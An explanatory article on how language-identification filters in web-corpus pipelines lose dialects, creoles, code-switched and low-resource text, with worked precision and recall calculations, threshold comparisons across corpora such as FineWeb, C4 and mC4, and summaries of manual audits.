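# How language identification errors remove dialects, creoles and low-resource languages from web corpora

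## How web text is sorted by language before a model is trained

Language identification (LID) is the automatic labelling of a text with its language. Companies and research groups that train large language models take most of their text from the web, and they usually run an LID program, called an identifier, over it early on. If they are building an English corpus (the text a model learns from), they keep the pages labelled English and set the rest aside. If they are building a multilingual corpus, they use the labels to group the pages by language.

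Identifying the language of a text is easy for much of the web. By the 1990s, programs that compared the frequencies of letter sequences had reached 99% accuracy on long enough documents in a single common language, according to *KréyoLID From Language Identification Towards Language Mining* (2025). Short texts, closely related varieties and mixed-language text remained hard. On such text, an identifier can let text in the wrong language into a corpus or keep text in the right language out. Anyone who reads the finished corpus can spot the text that was wrongly included, but not the text that was wrongly left out.

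### Dialects, creoles, mixed text and low-resource languages

A dialect is a form of a language that a region or social group shares, with its own regular grammar. In African American English (AAE), a dialect of American English, the *be* in "He be working Sundays" marks a habit: he usually works on Sundays. A creole is a language that arose from contact between languages and shares much of its vocabulary with one of them. Haitian Creole, in which "Mwen pa konnen" means "I don't know", takes its vocabulary largely from French but has a different grammar. Code-switching is the use of two or more languages in one text or sentence, as in the Spanish-English "Voy a llamar a mi boss porque I'm running late". A low-resource language has little digital text, even if many people speak it. Yoruba has tens of millions of speakers but makes up very little of the text on the web. *Variety* is the neutral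 word for any language, dialect or creole.

Many language identifiers take their labels from a standard list of codes, so it matters whether a variety counts as a language or a dialect. The fullest such list, ISO 639-3, gives three-letter codes to languages but not to dialects. Nigerian Pidgin has the code *pcm*, and linguists generally class it with the creoles, despite its name. Most of its words come from English, but it marks tense and aspect with separate words before the verb ("I dey go market", "I am going to the market"; "I don chop", "I have eaten"), and English speakers who have never learned it understand only part of it. African American English has distinctive grammar too, but it shares far more of its structure with other American English, and linguists normally count it as English, code *eng*. The distinction between language and dialect is partly a convention, because mutual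 intelligibility comes in degrees and the standard's criteria also include literature and group identity.

Under this convention, "English" is the correct label for AAE, so an English corpus loses AAE text when the identifier picks another language or gives English too low a score. Labeling Nigerian Pidgin as English is an error at any score, and the mislabeled text is missing from a Pidgin corpus whether or not the English corpus keeps it.

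### From crawl to corpus

*FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) describes the pipeline behind FineWeb, an English corpus from 2024. The builders download files from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages released in snapshots. They drop addresses on a blocklist of adult sites and extract the main text from each page's HTML. A language identifier then gives a confidence score that the text is English, and the builders keep the text if it scores at least 0.65. If a recipe page in Nigerian Pidgin scored 0.58 (an invented figure), they would discard it before running quality filters, which look for things like repeated words and missing punctuation, and before deduplication, which removes near-identical copies.

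About 40% of all documents passed FineWeb's English test. Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb2, a multilingual corpus, from the other 60%, which they relabelled with a different language identifier. They deduplicated before filtering, the reverse of the usual order, but still identified languages first. The recipe could still be included in FineWeb2 if the new identifier recognises Pidgin. A page of dialectal English with the same 0.58 score is less likely to be included. FineWeb2 exists to supply languages other than English, so even a correct label would not obviously help the page.

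Later filters cannot restore a page that the language filter has removed. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an English corpus of two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and were concerned about how much filters discard. They calculated that the traditional quality rules would have kept only 12.7 billion of their 39.1 billion documents. They relaxed the rules to keep 34.2 billion and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code. However, a language filter had already removed every document without an English score above 0.5. Their published breakdown by stage starts with exact deduplication, so it does not show the language filter's removals separately.

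The older audit *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) studied C4, an English corpus that Google researchers made from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. It found that C4's blocklist of banned words removed a disproportionate amount of African American English (AAE). The comparison was with an "uncleaned" version of 1.1 billion documents, all of which had already passed as English. The data therefore support the finding about the blocklist, but they also cannot show how much AAE the language step had removed first.

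Some builders do put the language step later. The Allen Institute for AI, in *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a web corpus for which it ran the English filter after the filters for length, symbols and repetition. Its reason was cost. The English filter was the slowest, and the filters commute: a page has to pass every one of them, so the order changes the computing bill and leaves the survivors the same. (This is not quite exact, since one intermediate step deletes single lines and so alters the text that the identifier scores.)

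The order of the filters does change how many removals are counted under each one. In that pipeline the English filter removed 6.2 billion documents, 2.4% of the pool, while the length filters removed 103.4 billion. The non-English share of the pool was probably higher than 2.4%. About 60% of documents failed FineWeb's English test, and if the two pools are at all alike, the earlier rules must have removed most of the non-English pages before the identifier ran.

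A pipeline can also test for language more than once. *CORTEX* (2026) describes three passes: a quick filter built into the text-extraction tool, then an identifier, then a quality-scoring model instructed to give lower scores to text outside the target language. A mixed-language page could therefore pass the identifier but still score lower on quality because of its language. A pipeline can instead label the text and leave filtering to later users. *Infini-News* (2026) ran an identifier on every article of at least 50 characters in its news archive and stored the top label with its confidence score, so they can set their own threshold.

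### How an identifier scores a sentence

Most identifiers in web pipelines work from character n-grams, short runs of neighbouring characters. *GlotCC* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2024) describes in detail an identifier called GlotLID, which by default uses runs of two to five characters. In the sentence "I dey go market", the word *market* contains fourteen such runs: *ma, ar, rk, ke, et, mar, ark, rke, ket, mark, arke, rket, marke* and *arket*. Some are common in English and rare elsewhere, while others, such as *ar* and *et*, appear in dozens of languages. The word *dey* contains only *de*, *ey* and *dey*.

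GlotLID uses the architecture of fastText, a text classifier from Facebook's AI laboratory, and the calculation goes as follows.

1. The program converts each n-gram into a slot number by hashing, a fixed arithmetic rule. FastText has two million slots by default, which saves memory. An n-gram that never occurred in the training text still lands in some slot.
2. Each slot holds an embedding, a list of numbers (256 of them in GlotLID) learned from labelled text. The program combines the embeddings of the sentence's words and n-grams into one list, *h*.
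3. Every label *l* has its own learned weights, and multiplying these with *h* gives a raw score, *s(l)*.
4. A formula called softmax turns the raw scores into confidence scores: *p(l)* = exp(*s(l)*) / Σ exp(*s(k)*), where the sum runs over every label *k* in the label set.
5. The program outputs the label with the highest *p* and, alongside it, the value of *p*.

The division in step 4 makes the confidence scores add up to 1 across the label set. Suppose English gets 0.58 for the Pidgin sentence. The remaining 0.42 has to go to other labels, even if Pidgin is not one of them. An ordinary identifier has no output for "none of these", so pipeline builders use the threshold instead and treat a low top score as a sign that the label is wrong. Kargaran and colleagues point out that this works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that labels with a score of 0.6 are right about 60% of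 the time. They also gave GlotLID 157 "undetermined" labels for scripts on which they had no reliable training data, and a few more for noise such as garbled PDF text.

A confidence score does not measure how much of a page is in the identified language. *Mangosteen* (2025), which presents a Thai corpus, plots fastText's scores for Thai against the share of Thai characters on each page. Some pages scored 0.5 or higher although Thai characters made up only 10 to 40% of the text.

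Language identifiers are also less accurate on short texts, because these contain few n-grams. *Infini-News* quotes reported accuracies for lingua, an identifier designed for short inputs, of about 99% on full sentences, 94% on word pairs and 74% on single words. This gives corpus builders a reason to label whole pages, but a page then gets one label even when its lines are in different languages.

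### Identifiers and thresholds in use

Four identifiers come up again and again in work on web corpora.

- CLD2 is the second version of the Compact Language Detector, and *Sorting the Babble in Babel* (2025) includes it among the identifiers tested on a database of scholarly publications.
- CLD3, its successor, is a lightweight neural network with 107 languages, designed for short text and quick answers, as *What Language is This?* (2026) describes it.
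- FastText, when the name refers to an identifier, usually means a ready-made model called lid.176. It covers 176 languages, and its training text came mainly from Wikipedia, according to *DIVERS-Bench* (2025).
- GlotLID grew from 1,665 languages in its first version to 2,102 labels in version 3.0. That total includes the labels for noise and undetermined scripts and counts some languages once per script; Penedo and colleagues put the number of languages at 1,880.

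The name fastText can be confusing because it refers both to lid.176 and to the general method. GlotLID and OpenLID (about 200 languages) are also fastText models, but with different training data and label sets. *OpenLID-v3* (2026) calls classifiers of this type the de facto standard for large corpora because they are fast and perform well across many languages. Penedo and colleagues rejected more complex neural networks as too slow and expensive at this scale.

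The world has more than 7,000 languages, so even GlotLID leaves most of them out. Penedo and colleagues write that pages in a language with no label either disappear or end up under another language.

The table lists the settings used for some well-known corpora. C4, CC-100 and mC4 are no longer current, but they had considerable influence on models and later pipelines.

| Corpus | Year | Identifier | Threshold | Unit |
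|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (historical) | 2019 | langdetect | 0.99 | page |
| CC-100, from the CCNet pipeline (historical) | 2020 | fastText lid.176 | 0.5 | page |
| mC4 (historical) | 2021 | CLD3 | 0.7 | page |
| FineWeb | 2024 | fastText lid.176 | 0.65 | page |
| Nemotron-CC | 2024 | CLD2 and fastText lid.176 | 0.3 for fastText | page |
| FineWeb2 | 2025 | GlotLID | 0.3 to 0.9, by language | page |
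| Dolma 3 (the Olmo 3 corpus) | 2025 | fastText lid.176 | 0.65 | page |
| CuraWeb | 2026 | fastText | 0.5 | page |

The values for CC-100, mC4 and FineWeb come from Penedo and colleagues. The C4 row follows *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced the corpus, and the Nemotron-CC row follows *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024).

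The pipeline for OSCAR, an older multilingual corpus, labels each line as well as each page. Kargaran and colleagues note that it used a fastText model covering 176 languages. They reused the pipeline with GlotLID instead and added a warning for any page where at least 60% of the lines have a different label from the page. They consider this mismatch a frequent sign of noise, though a page that really mixes languages could trigger the same warning.

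The thresholds vary widely. FineWeb, Dolma 3 and Nemotron-CC all use lid.176, but a page that this model scores at 0.58 for English fails in FineWeb and Dolma 3 and passes Nemotron-CC's fastText test. Thresholds have also changed over time. The original Dolma corpus used 0.5, which Mangosteen adopted for its comparison of identifiers, and Dolma 3 uses 0.65. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA continued to use its Nemotron-CC recipe for three snapshots from 2025. The company also translated pages from nine large languages, including Chinese, French and Polish, into English, which gave text in those languages alone a second way into its English data.

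### Precision, recall and false positive rate

Suppose a crawl contains 1,000 pages, 50 of them in Nigerian Pidgin, and an identifier labels 40 pages as Pidgin, 30 of them correctly. Precision, the share of texts given a label that are in that language, is 30 out of 40, or 75%. Recall, the share of texts in a language that receive its label and are kept, is 30 out of 50, or 60%, if no confidence threshold is applied. The false positive rate, the share of texts in other languages that wrongly get the label, is 10 out of 950, or about 1%. Even at this low rate, a quarter of the pages labelled Pidgin are wrong, because pages in other languages far outnumber those in Pidgin. If recall and the false positive rate stay the same, precision falls as a language gets rarer.

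If a threshold then removes eight of the ten wrong pages and six of the thirty right ones, precision rises to 24 out of 26, or 92%, and the false positive rate drops to 2 out of 950, about 0.2%. Recall, however, falls to 24 out of 50, or 48%. A builder who looks only at the Pidgin corpus sees a clear improvement, although more than half of the Pidgin in the crawl is now missing from it.

Recall figures also depend on the test set. *CORTEX* cites a recall of 1.000 for English on WiLI-2018, a standard benchmark, as grounds for relying on fastText. A dialect that barely appears in the benchmark could have much lower recall without changing that figure. Precision is easier to check than recall. Someone who reads Pidgin can count the mistakes in the 26 pages in the corpus, but to work out recall they would need the other 974 pages, which most builders do not publish.

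## Why classifiers lose rare, closely related and mixed varieties

A false positive rate that looks negligible in a test can make a rare language's corpus unusable. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) describe training identifiers at Google for up to 1,629 languages, in the hope of building a thousand-language web corpus. The largest identifier reached a median F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 97.9% on held-out test sentences. But when they ran a 224-language version with a similar score on about 100 billion web documents, the text it collected for most of the languages was too noisy to use. They explain this with a formula and a catalogue of errors, which also help explain why wanted text goes missing.

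### Precision on the open web

Suppose a crawl contains *N* texts, and a share *x* of them is in the target language. The identifier has recall *r*, so it gives the right label to *rxN* texts. The other (1 − *x*)*N* texts are in other languages. At a false positive rate of *f*, the identifier wrongly gives the same label to *f*(1 − *x*)*N* of them. Precision is therefore *rxN* / (*rxN* + *f*(1 − *x*)*N*). *N* cancels, which leaves:

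precision = *xr* / (*xr* + (1 − *x*)*f*)

Caswell and colleagues write *x* as a percentage, but the formula only works if *x* is a fraction, with 1% entered as 0.01.

In their example, the web has 100 billion pages, of which 10,000 are in the target language, so *x* is one in ten million. The identifier has a recall of 99%, so it finds 9,900 of those pages. Its false positive rate is 0.01%, so it also mislabels about 10 million of the other pages as the target language. Precision is 9,900 divided by 10,009,900, or about 0.1%. The table shows the same calculation for the same identifier and more common languages.

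| Pages in the language, out of 100 billion | Correctly labelled | Wrongly labelled | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 990 million | 9.9 million | 99% |
| 100 million | 99 million | 10 million | 91% |
| 10 million | 9.9 million | 10 million | 50% |
| 1 million | 990,000 | 10 million | 9% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 10 million | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 10 million | 0.1% |

This identifier would look excellent in an ordinary test. If the test set has equal amounts of text in each of 101 languages, *x* is 1/101 and the formula gives a precision of 99%.

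The false positive rate also varies more than the formula suggests, because it is an average over all the other languages, weighted by how much text each has. Suppose an identifier labels 1% of English pages as Nigerian Pidgin and never makes that mistake with any other language. In the balanced test, English is one of 100 other languages, so *f* is 0.01%. If English makes up 40% of the web, roughly the share of pages that passed FineWeb's English test, *f* rises to 0.4% and the crawl yields 400 million false positives. Caswell and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the false positive rate against major languages such as English, alongside precision and recall.

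### How rarity lowers recall

The worked example assumes a recall of 99%, but rarity can also lower recall. Dent, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2026) explain this with Bayes' rule in *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* The probability that a text *X* is in language *ℓ* is proportional to *P*(*X* | *ℓ*) × *P*(*ℓ*), where *P*(*X* | *ℓ*) measures how well the text fits the language and *P*(*ℓ*), the prior, is how likely the language is before anyone looks at the text.

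In their illustration English has a prior of 0.40 and a rare language has a prior of one in a million. The text fits the rare language a hundred times better than it fits English:

- English: 0.0001 × 0.40 = 0.00004
- Rare language: 0.01 × 0.000001 = 0.00000001

English is still 4,000 times more likely. The text would have to fit the rare language more than 400,000 times better to get the right label. That can happen if the two languages use different scripts, but it is much less likely between a creole and the language that supplied most of its vocabulary. An identifier that got every text in the rare language wrong would lose almost nothing in overall accuracy, so the failure would not show up in the usual summary figures.

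FastText and CLD3 learn the prior from the proportions of languages in their training text, rather than storing it as a separate number. Developers can change those proportions by adding text in rare languages or leaving out text in common ones. Caswell and colleagues used the same amount of text for every language because they wanted high recall for languages with little text on the web. An identifier trained this way starts out treating Quechua and English as equally likely, so fairly weak evidence can lead it to label an English page as Quechua.

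Dent and colleagues describe a double bind. Even after rebalancing, an identifier still tends to assign text without obvious clues to a dominant language, and it may also come to rely on a few shallow features of the rare language that appear in web noise too. The identifier behind the OSCAR corpus had no such rebalancing, so Caswell and colleagues expected it to have higher precision and lower recall than theirs.

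Information about where a page came from could improve the prior. Louisiana Creole has a few thousand speakers and is extremely rare on the web as a whole, but it is one of the two main languages in the Facebook and Discord groups working to revive it. CLD2 accepted hints such as the expected language or the page's top-level domain. According to Dent and colleagues, fastText and CLD3, which most current pipelines rely on, cannot easily use such hints.

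### Related languages

A common relative is a closely related language with far more text on the web, as English is to Nigerian Pidgin. Caswell and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of separating the two with pairs of sentences. An identifier trained on some Pidgin has a fair chance of distinguishing "Abeg, you fit help me?" from the English "please, can you help me?" But "Born August 28, 1991" and "Structured, goal-oriented education" are the same in both languages. Formal Pidgin is often harder than informal Pidgin to distinguish from English. The text labelled Pidgin in their crawl included an English advertising sentence about a product with a stronger strap.

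Some sentences are valid in more than one language, so they have no single right label. *CHALIS* (2026), a test set of difficult cases for language identification, gives the example "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem"), which is correct in both Czech and Slovak, so no identifier can choose between them from the text alone. Such sentences can be common. For *OpenLID-v3*, a native speaker rechecked a set of samples labelled Nynorsk, one of the two written standards of Norwegian, and found that 40% were also valid in Bokmål, the other standard.

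An unsupported relative is a related language missing from the label set. Most of the text labelled Uyghur in the Google crawl was really Kazakh and Kyrgyz in Arabic script. The identifier had labels for both languages, but its developers had trained it to recognise them only in Cyrillic. The same thing happened recently with Serbian, which people write in both Cyrillic and Latin script. *OpenLID-v3* reports that the previous version of the identifier recognised Serbian only in Cyrillic, and that half of the text labelled Bosnian in HPLT 3.0, a large multilingual web corpus, was Serbian in Latin script. The error damaged both the Bosnian corpus, which gained Serbian text, and the Serbian corpus, which lost it.

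A missing label can also distort a test. The earlier OpenLID classified 31% of the Occitan samples in one standard benchmark as Ligurian, a language of north-western Italy. Four of the benchmark's seven "Occitan" translations were actually in Francoprovençal, for which the identifier had no label. Some varieties, such as Guinea-Bissau Creole, have both a common relative and an unsupported one. Its common relative is Portuguese, and its unsupported relative in the Google crawl was Papiamentu, a Caribbean creole.

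### Accidents of spelling and storage

Identifiers that count n-grams also confuse unrelated languages, because a few frequent n-grams can skew the result. Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya, is the clearest case in the Google crawl. The fifth most common four-letter sequence in Oromo training text is *essa*, and *ess*, *sa* and several of the single letters in "essay" are also very frequent in Oromo, so each "essay" in an English sentence adds evidence for Oromo. Caswell and colleagues found that half of the supposed Oromo text consisted of English sentences containing the word at least three times.

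Stretched spellings have a similar effect, since holding down a key can repeat an n-gram any number of times. The identifier labelled one line in the crawl, "why you always lyyyin", as Twi, a language of Ghana. The paper lists the line as general internet noise, but it is also English, and it leaves out *are*, as African American English allows. The stretched spelling probably contributed more to the error than the grammar did, though one line is not enough to be sure. Still, the example shows that text treated as noise in a Twi corpus can be English text that is missing from an English corpus.

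Some people put a space between all their letters, l i k e t h i s. This breaks up the longer letter sequences and leaves the identifier with little more than the frequencies of single letters. In the Google crawl, most of the text labelled Chechen was Russian written this way, and a simple pattern search found spaced-out letters in 72% of the text labelled Lambadi, a language of India. The label such text gets depends largely on the quirks of the particular identifier. Caswell and colleagues found different kinds of junk under different labels, such as HTML code under Dimli and garbled PDFs under Varhadi.

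FastText adds another problem because it hashes n-grams into a limited number of slots (two million by default, one million in GlotLID). The 26 letters of the English alphabet alone allow almost 12 million five-letter sequences, and the world's writing systems allow far more. Most of these never occur, but different n-grams still have to share slots. As Kargaran and colleagues point out, an n-gram that was not in the training data gets whatever values other n-grams gave its slot during training.

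These collisions bias identifiers towards languages with a lot of training text, and towards languages such as Chinese whose large character sets produce many n-grams. An identifier can even give a language a high score for text in a script that was absent from the training data. The same mechanism plausibly affects dialect spellings and creole words that are missing from the training text, but Kargaran and colleagues discuss it mainly for unfamiliar scripts.

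### Training text unlike the web

Training text for small languages often comes from a few sources, such as Wikipedia, news sites and religious books, which can look quite different from writing on the open web. When Caswell and colleagues asked native speakers of Chechen to write sentences, the writers used the digit 1 in place of the letter palochka, which many keyboards lack. The identifier trained on these sentences might therefore have trouble with Chechen that uses the proper letter.

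Training text can also be in the wrong language. When Penedo and colleagues built FineWeb2, they found two terabytes of text labelled Dagbani, a language of Ghana with around a million speakers, and most of it was English and German. They traced the problem to small Wikipedias, where editors copy English articles for later translation and leave some standard pages in English. Since developers often train identifiers on Wikipedia, an identifier could easily have learned to treat English words as a sign of Dagbani. The next filter required at least two common Dagbani words on each page, but it missed the mistake because its word list came from the same Wikipedia and contained many English words. After the researchers cleaned the list, the filter removed more than 99% of the supposed Dagbani.

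The corrected filter clearly improved the Dagbani corpus, but it also left some English pages in neither the Dagbani nor the English corpus. These pages had been mislabeled as Dagbani and, like everything in FineWeb2, had already failed FineWeb's English test. The paper does not describe the kind of English they contained. It could have been mostly product listings and page menus, or it could have included a good deal of dialect and mixed text.

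### How wanted text drops out

The errors described so far mostly assign text to the wrong language. A text that someone wants in a corpus can be left out in four ways.

A filter can discard a page even when the top label is correct, because that label's score may be below the threshold. Suppose a food blogger in Texas writes a post that is half English and half Spanish. The identifier gives English 0.55, Spanish 0.42 and all other languages together 0.03, which is a fair description of the page. FineWeb and Dolma 3 would discard it, because both require 0.65 for English. A Spanish corpus would also miss it, even with a very low threshold, because the page's top label is English. If the blogger had published the two halves separately, each would probably have passed in its own language.

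Closely related labels split the score in a similar way. Early versions of GlotLID had labels for some individual languages and also for the macrolanguages that contain them (single codes that each cover several closely related languages). Kargaran and colleagues found that the model often split the probability between the two. Penedo and colleagues likewise argue that a language with a close relative needs a lower threshold than one the identifier recognises easily.

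Their tables show that a single threshold would affect languages unevenly. A threshold of about 0.7 removes 3% of the pages labelled Arabic but 25% of those labelled Hindi or Telugu. For Swahili, even a lower threshold of 0.54 removes 70%. These percentages include pages that were mislabelled, so they do not measure lost recall. Models trained on the remaining Swahili pages did better than models trained on all of them, which suggests that much of the removed text was of little use for training.

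When a wrong label scores higher than the right one, lowering the threshold does not help, because the page is already under the wrong label. *OpenLID-v3* introduced a "not a language" label for computer code and garbled characters, but in transcripts of parliamentary debates from Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia, ordinary speech also received this label. The transcripts most often mislabelled this way had long run-on sentences, little punctuation and colloquial wording. A label designed to keep out noise can therefore also remove informal writing, including text in dialects that people mostly write informally.

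A classifier may have no label for a variety. No major identifier has one for Louisiana Creole, which in effect sets its prior probability to zero. When Dent and colleagues typed "Mo sòr fé ègzemp-çila pou montré kofè li marsh pa" ("I just made this example to show why it does not work") into Google Translate, it identified the sentence as Bambara, a West African language. They write that on social media, Louisiana Creole is usually misidentified as French.

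Developers also sometimes remove labels. The second version of OpenLID dropped three languages that had caused problems. The third merges eight Arabic dialects under one label, and merges Bambara with Dyula because speakers of each can understand the other. Merging keeps the text available, but a corpus builder who wants only Dyula can no longer find it by its label. Kargaran and colleagues removed or merged any GlotLID label whose F1 stayed below 0.7 on their validation data. Closely related varieties are the most likely to score badly on such a test and therefore to lose their own labels.

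Finally, a filter can delete sentences whose language label differs from their page's. Caswell and colleagues ran their identifier on every sentence, gave each page the most common label among its sentences, and deleted the sentences that had a different one. If 11 of the Texan blogger's 20 sentences were labelled English, the filter would delete the nine in Spanish. In a match report in Nigerian Pidgin, also invented, 11 of 20 sentences might consist largely of names, scores and stock phrases and be labelled English. The filter would then label the page English and delete the nine sentences that were most recognisably Pidgin.

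They acknowledge that the method may have lowered recall on multilingual pages, but they kept it because it removed a lot of noise and saved storage. Kargaran and colleagues also filter out pages where most lines get a different language label from the page as a whole.

### From a noisy corpus to a smaller one

False positives can also cause losses indirectly, by making a small corpus so noisy that its builders drop the language or apply a stricter filter. A stricter filter will usually remove some correctly labeled text as well. According to Penedo and colleagues, text from a common related language sometimes makes up more than 90% of a low-resource corpus. *What Language is This?* likewise warns that mislabeled lines can outnumber correct ones.

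The builders of HPLT 4.0 chose a stricter rule, accepting a label only when OpenLID-v3 and GlotLID both assign it. *OpenLID-v3* tested this rule on Ligurian, Venetian and Friulian, three regional languages of Italy. Compared with GlotLID alone, the rule raised average precision from 97.6% to 98.5% and lowered average recall from 75.2% to 69.0%. It removed 45% of the Venetian samples, while the numbers for Ligurian and Friulian hardly changed.

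For about 120 Twitter users who write in Bosnian, Croatian or Serbian, the two identifiers never agreed on any of these labels, so the rule kept nothing. Its false positive rate and its recall were both zero.

Filters based on word lists can also be too strict. Penedo and colleagues tried to clean up low-resource corpora by keeping only pages that contained words typical of the language and uncommon elsewhere. Nigerian Pidgin shares so much vocabulary with English that its list was short, so the filter removed genuine Pidgin pages. They noticed this when they inspected the results, and added a rule to keep pages whose URLs contained terms such as "pidgin" or "naija".

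### Raising the threshold

Raising a threshold can only lower recall or leave it unchanged, because a text that failed at 0.5 will also fail at 0.7. The same is true of the false positive rate. What happens to precision depends on which of the two falls faster, as becomes clear when the formula is rearranged:

precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *x*)/*x*) × (*f*/*r*))

For a given language, *x* is fixed, so precision rises only if *f* falls by a larger proportion than *r*. A stricter score threshold usually has this effect, since wrong labels tend to have lower scores than right ones. For a rare language, however, *f* has to fall much further. In the example with 10,000 pages, the corpus contains 9,900 right pages and 10 million wrong ones. To reach 90% precision without losing any right pages, the builder would have to remove 99.99% of the wrong ones, leaving 1,100. If the scores of right and wrong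 pages overlap, a threshold that strict will remove right pages too. If it removed half of them, only 550 wrong pages could remain at 90% precision.

A confidence threshold first removes the correctly labelled pages with the lowest scores. Judging by how identifiers work, these will often be short pages, pages that mix languages and pages that closely resemble a more common related language. A strict threshold for Nigerian Pidgin would therefore tend to favour informal Pidgin over formal Pidgin, which is closer to English. A strict threshold for English would instead favour pages that look most like the training text, and would be most likely to remove pages written in a dialect or with a good deal of another language mixed in.

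At the scale of the web, the pages a classifier misses are almost impossible to find by reading. If recall in the example fell to 50%, the 5,000 missing pages would be scattered among almost 100 billion others. Someone reading discarded pages at random would have to read about 20 million to expect to find one.

Caswell and colleagues had people judge the precision of their web text, but measured recall on clean sentences held out from training. They list the unfiltered crawl as having 100% recall, so their figures include the text lost to later filters but not the text the identifier had already missed on the web.

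We can predict from an identifier's design which kinds of text will be lost, but not how much. The 99% recall and 0.01% false positive rate are illustrative assumptions, as are the priors used by Dent and colleagues. The real values depend on the identifier, the variety and the kind of writing. For example, an identifier is likely to label some formal Nigerian Pidgin pages as English, but we can't tell from the formula whether it will mislabel 5% or 60% of such pages.

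Even *x*, the language's share of the web, is uncertain. Caswell and colleagues caution that existing estimates of how much web text each language has probably come from highly imperfect identifiers. If those identifiers miss most of a language's text, the language will appear rarer than it is.

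## Manual audits of multilingual web corpora

The most direct way to check an identifier's labels is to read the text. An auditor draws a random sample from the text filed under a language and counts how much of it is in that language. This provides an estimate of precision but not of recall, because the sample contains only text that the pipeline kept. However, auditors sometimes find one language's missing text in another language's corpus.

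### Ratings of the Google crawl

Caswell and colleagues showed samples of their web text in 17 languages to people who spoke the language or a close relative of it, and asked whether each sentence was in the right language. On held-out test sentences, their 224-language identifier had a median F1 of 96.8%. In the crawl, the median share of sentences in the right language was 5.5%. (The 17 figures in their appendix actually have a median of 6%, which makes no practical difference.)

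Divehi, the language of the Maldives, had the highest share of genuine text, 98.8%, partly because no other language uses its script. Cherokee also has its own script, but only 16% of the text labeled Cherokee was genuine, because people use Cherokee letters that look like Latin ones to decorate words in other languages. The genuine share was about half for Twi, 5% for Oromo, 4% for Bhojpuri (a relative of Hindi) and 2% for Swiss German. The raters found no Guinea-Bissau Creole in the text with that label. Even if 3% of that text had been genuine, though, a sample of 100 sentences would have contained none of it about one time in twenty.

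Larger corpora tended to have lower precision. Across the 17 languages, precision had a correlation of −0.71 with the logarithm of the number of sentences collected. The two terabytes of supposed Dagbani in FineWeb2 fit this pattern.

### An audit of five public corpora

In *Quality at a Glance*, Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021) audited five corpora that, unlike the private Google crawl, anyone could download. OSCAR and mC4 are monolingual, with a separate collection of text for each language. CCAligned, ParaCrawl and WikiMatrix are parallel corpora, which pair sentences with their supposed translations and are mainly used to train translation systems.

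The researchers recruited 51 volunteers, who between them were proficient in about 70 languages. For each language they audited, they drew 100 random lines, or took all the lines if there were fewer. One person rated each line, using these codes:

- Correct (C) covers natural sentences (CC), single words and short phrases (CS), and boilerplate such as menu text or reference numbers (CB).
- Wrong translation (X) applies only to parallel corpora. Both sentences are in the right languages, but they don't mean the same thing.
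- Wrong language (WL) means that the line, or either half of a pair, is in some other language.
- Not language (NL) covers garbled characters, code and lone proper names.

If no speaker was available, volunteers used dictionaries and web searches. Searching for a whole sentence often led to the original page, where the address or a headline identified the language. Rating 100 lines took from under two minutes to two hours. Raters had instructions to be lenient and to accept a line if most of it was in the right language, so the results are closer to an upper bound on quality than to a neutral estimate.

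The table gives the macro-averages, in which every audited language counts equally.

| Corpus | Languages audited | Correct | Wrong translation | Wrong language | Not language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | 65 | 29.25% | 29.46% | 9.44% | 31.42% |
| ParaCrawl | 21 | 76.14% | 19.17% | 3.43% | 1.13% |
| WikiMatrix | 20 | 23.74% | 68.18% | 6.08% | 1.60% |
| OSCAR | 51 | 87.21% | – | 6.26% | 6.54% |
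| mC4 | 48 | 72.40% | – | 15.98% | 11.40% |

Of the 205 samples, 15 had no correct sentence and 87 were less than half correct. Identification errors don't account for all of these, because 63 of the 87 came from CCAligned and WikiMatrix, where many errors were bad translations between correctly identified languages. The two monolingual corpora contain no translation pairs, and 20 of their 99 samples were less than half correct. Seven of the 15 samples with no correct sentence came from OSCAR, each from a language corpus with fewer than 100 lines in total.

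The averages describe only the languages audited, which were not chosen at random. Kreutzer and colleagues chose at least the ten smallest languages in each corpus, then added others for which they could find speakers. They also tested how well non-speakers could audit the data. Raters who didn't know the language agreed with proficient speakers 79% of the time on whether a CCAligned pair was correct. They agreed 98% of the time on OSCAR, where they only had to judge a single text, even with the full set of codes. Recognising the wrong language therefore seems easier than judging a translation, at least when the languages are not too similar.

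The audit provides little information about dialects. Raters didn't know how to handle a sentence in a related dialect, and the researchers list close dialects among the issues they ignored. An "English" sample could have contained no African American English and still have scored well.

### Averages by language and by sentence

The builders of these corpora had not reported most of the problems. One reason is that the usual way of averaging hides them. If a corpus has *L* languages, and language *l* has *n(l)* sentences, of which a share *w(l)* is in the wrong language, there are two ways to average:

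macro-average = Σ *w(l)* / *L*

micro-average = Σ *n(l)* *w(l)* / Σ *n(l)*

In mC4, raters found that 1.01% of the English sample and 58.42% of the Shona sample were in the wrong language. The corpus has about 3.08 billion English sentences and 326,000 Shona ones. The average error rate for these two languages is 29.7% when they are weighted equally (the macro-average) but 1.02% when they are weighted by number of sentences (the micro-average), so Shona barely affects the micro-average.

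Across all the audited languages, the micro-average for wrong-language text was 2.33% in mC4 and 0.52% in OSCAR, compared with macro-averages of 15.98% and 6.26%. English alone made up 36% of the sentences in mC4 and 43% in OSCAR. The eight largest languages in mC4 made up 63% of its sentences, and the text in all eight was of good quality.

Corpus builders had also concentrated their checks on larger languages. CCAligned's builders had people check document matches in six languages and reported precision above 90%. They tested the sentence pairs by training translation systems for six European languages. Neither test would have revealed that most of the smaller corpora were unusable.

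### Text filed under another language

Language identifiers often confused a language with a common related one, but related languages they didn't support also caused errors. Much of the text labeled Shona in mC4 was Kinyarwanda, another Bantu language, for which CLD3, the identifier used to build mC4, had no label. Much of the text labeled Hawaiian was Twi, even though the two languages are unrelated.

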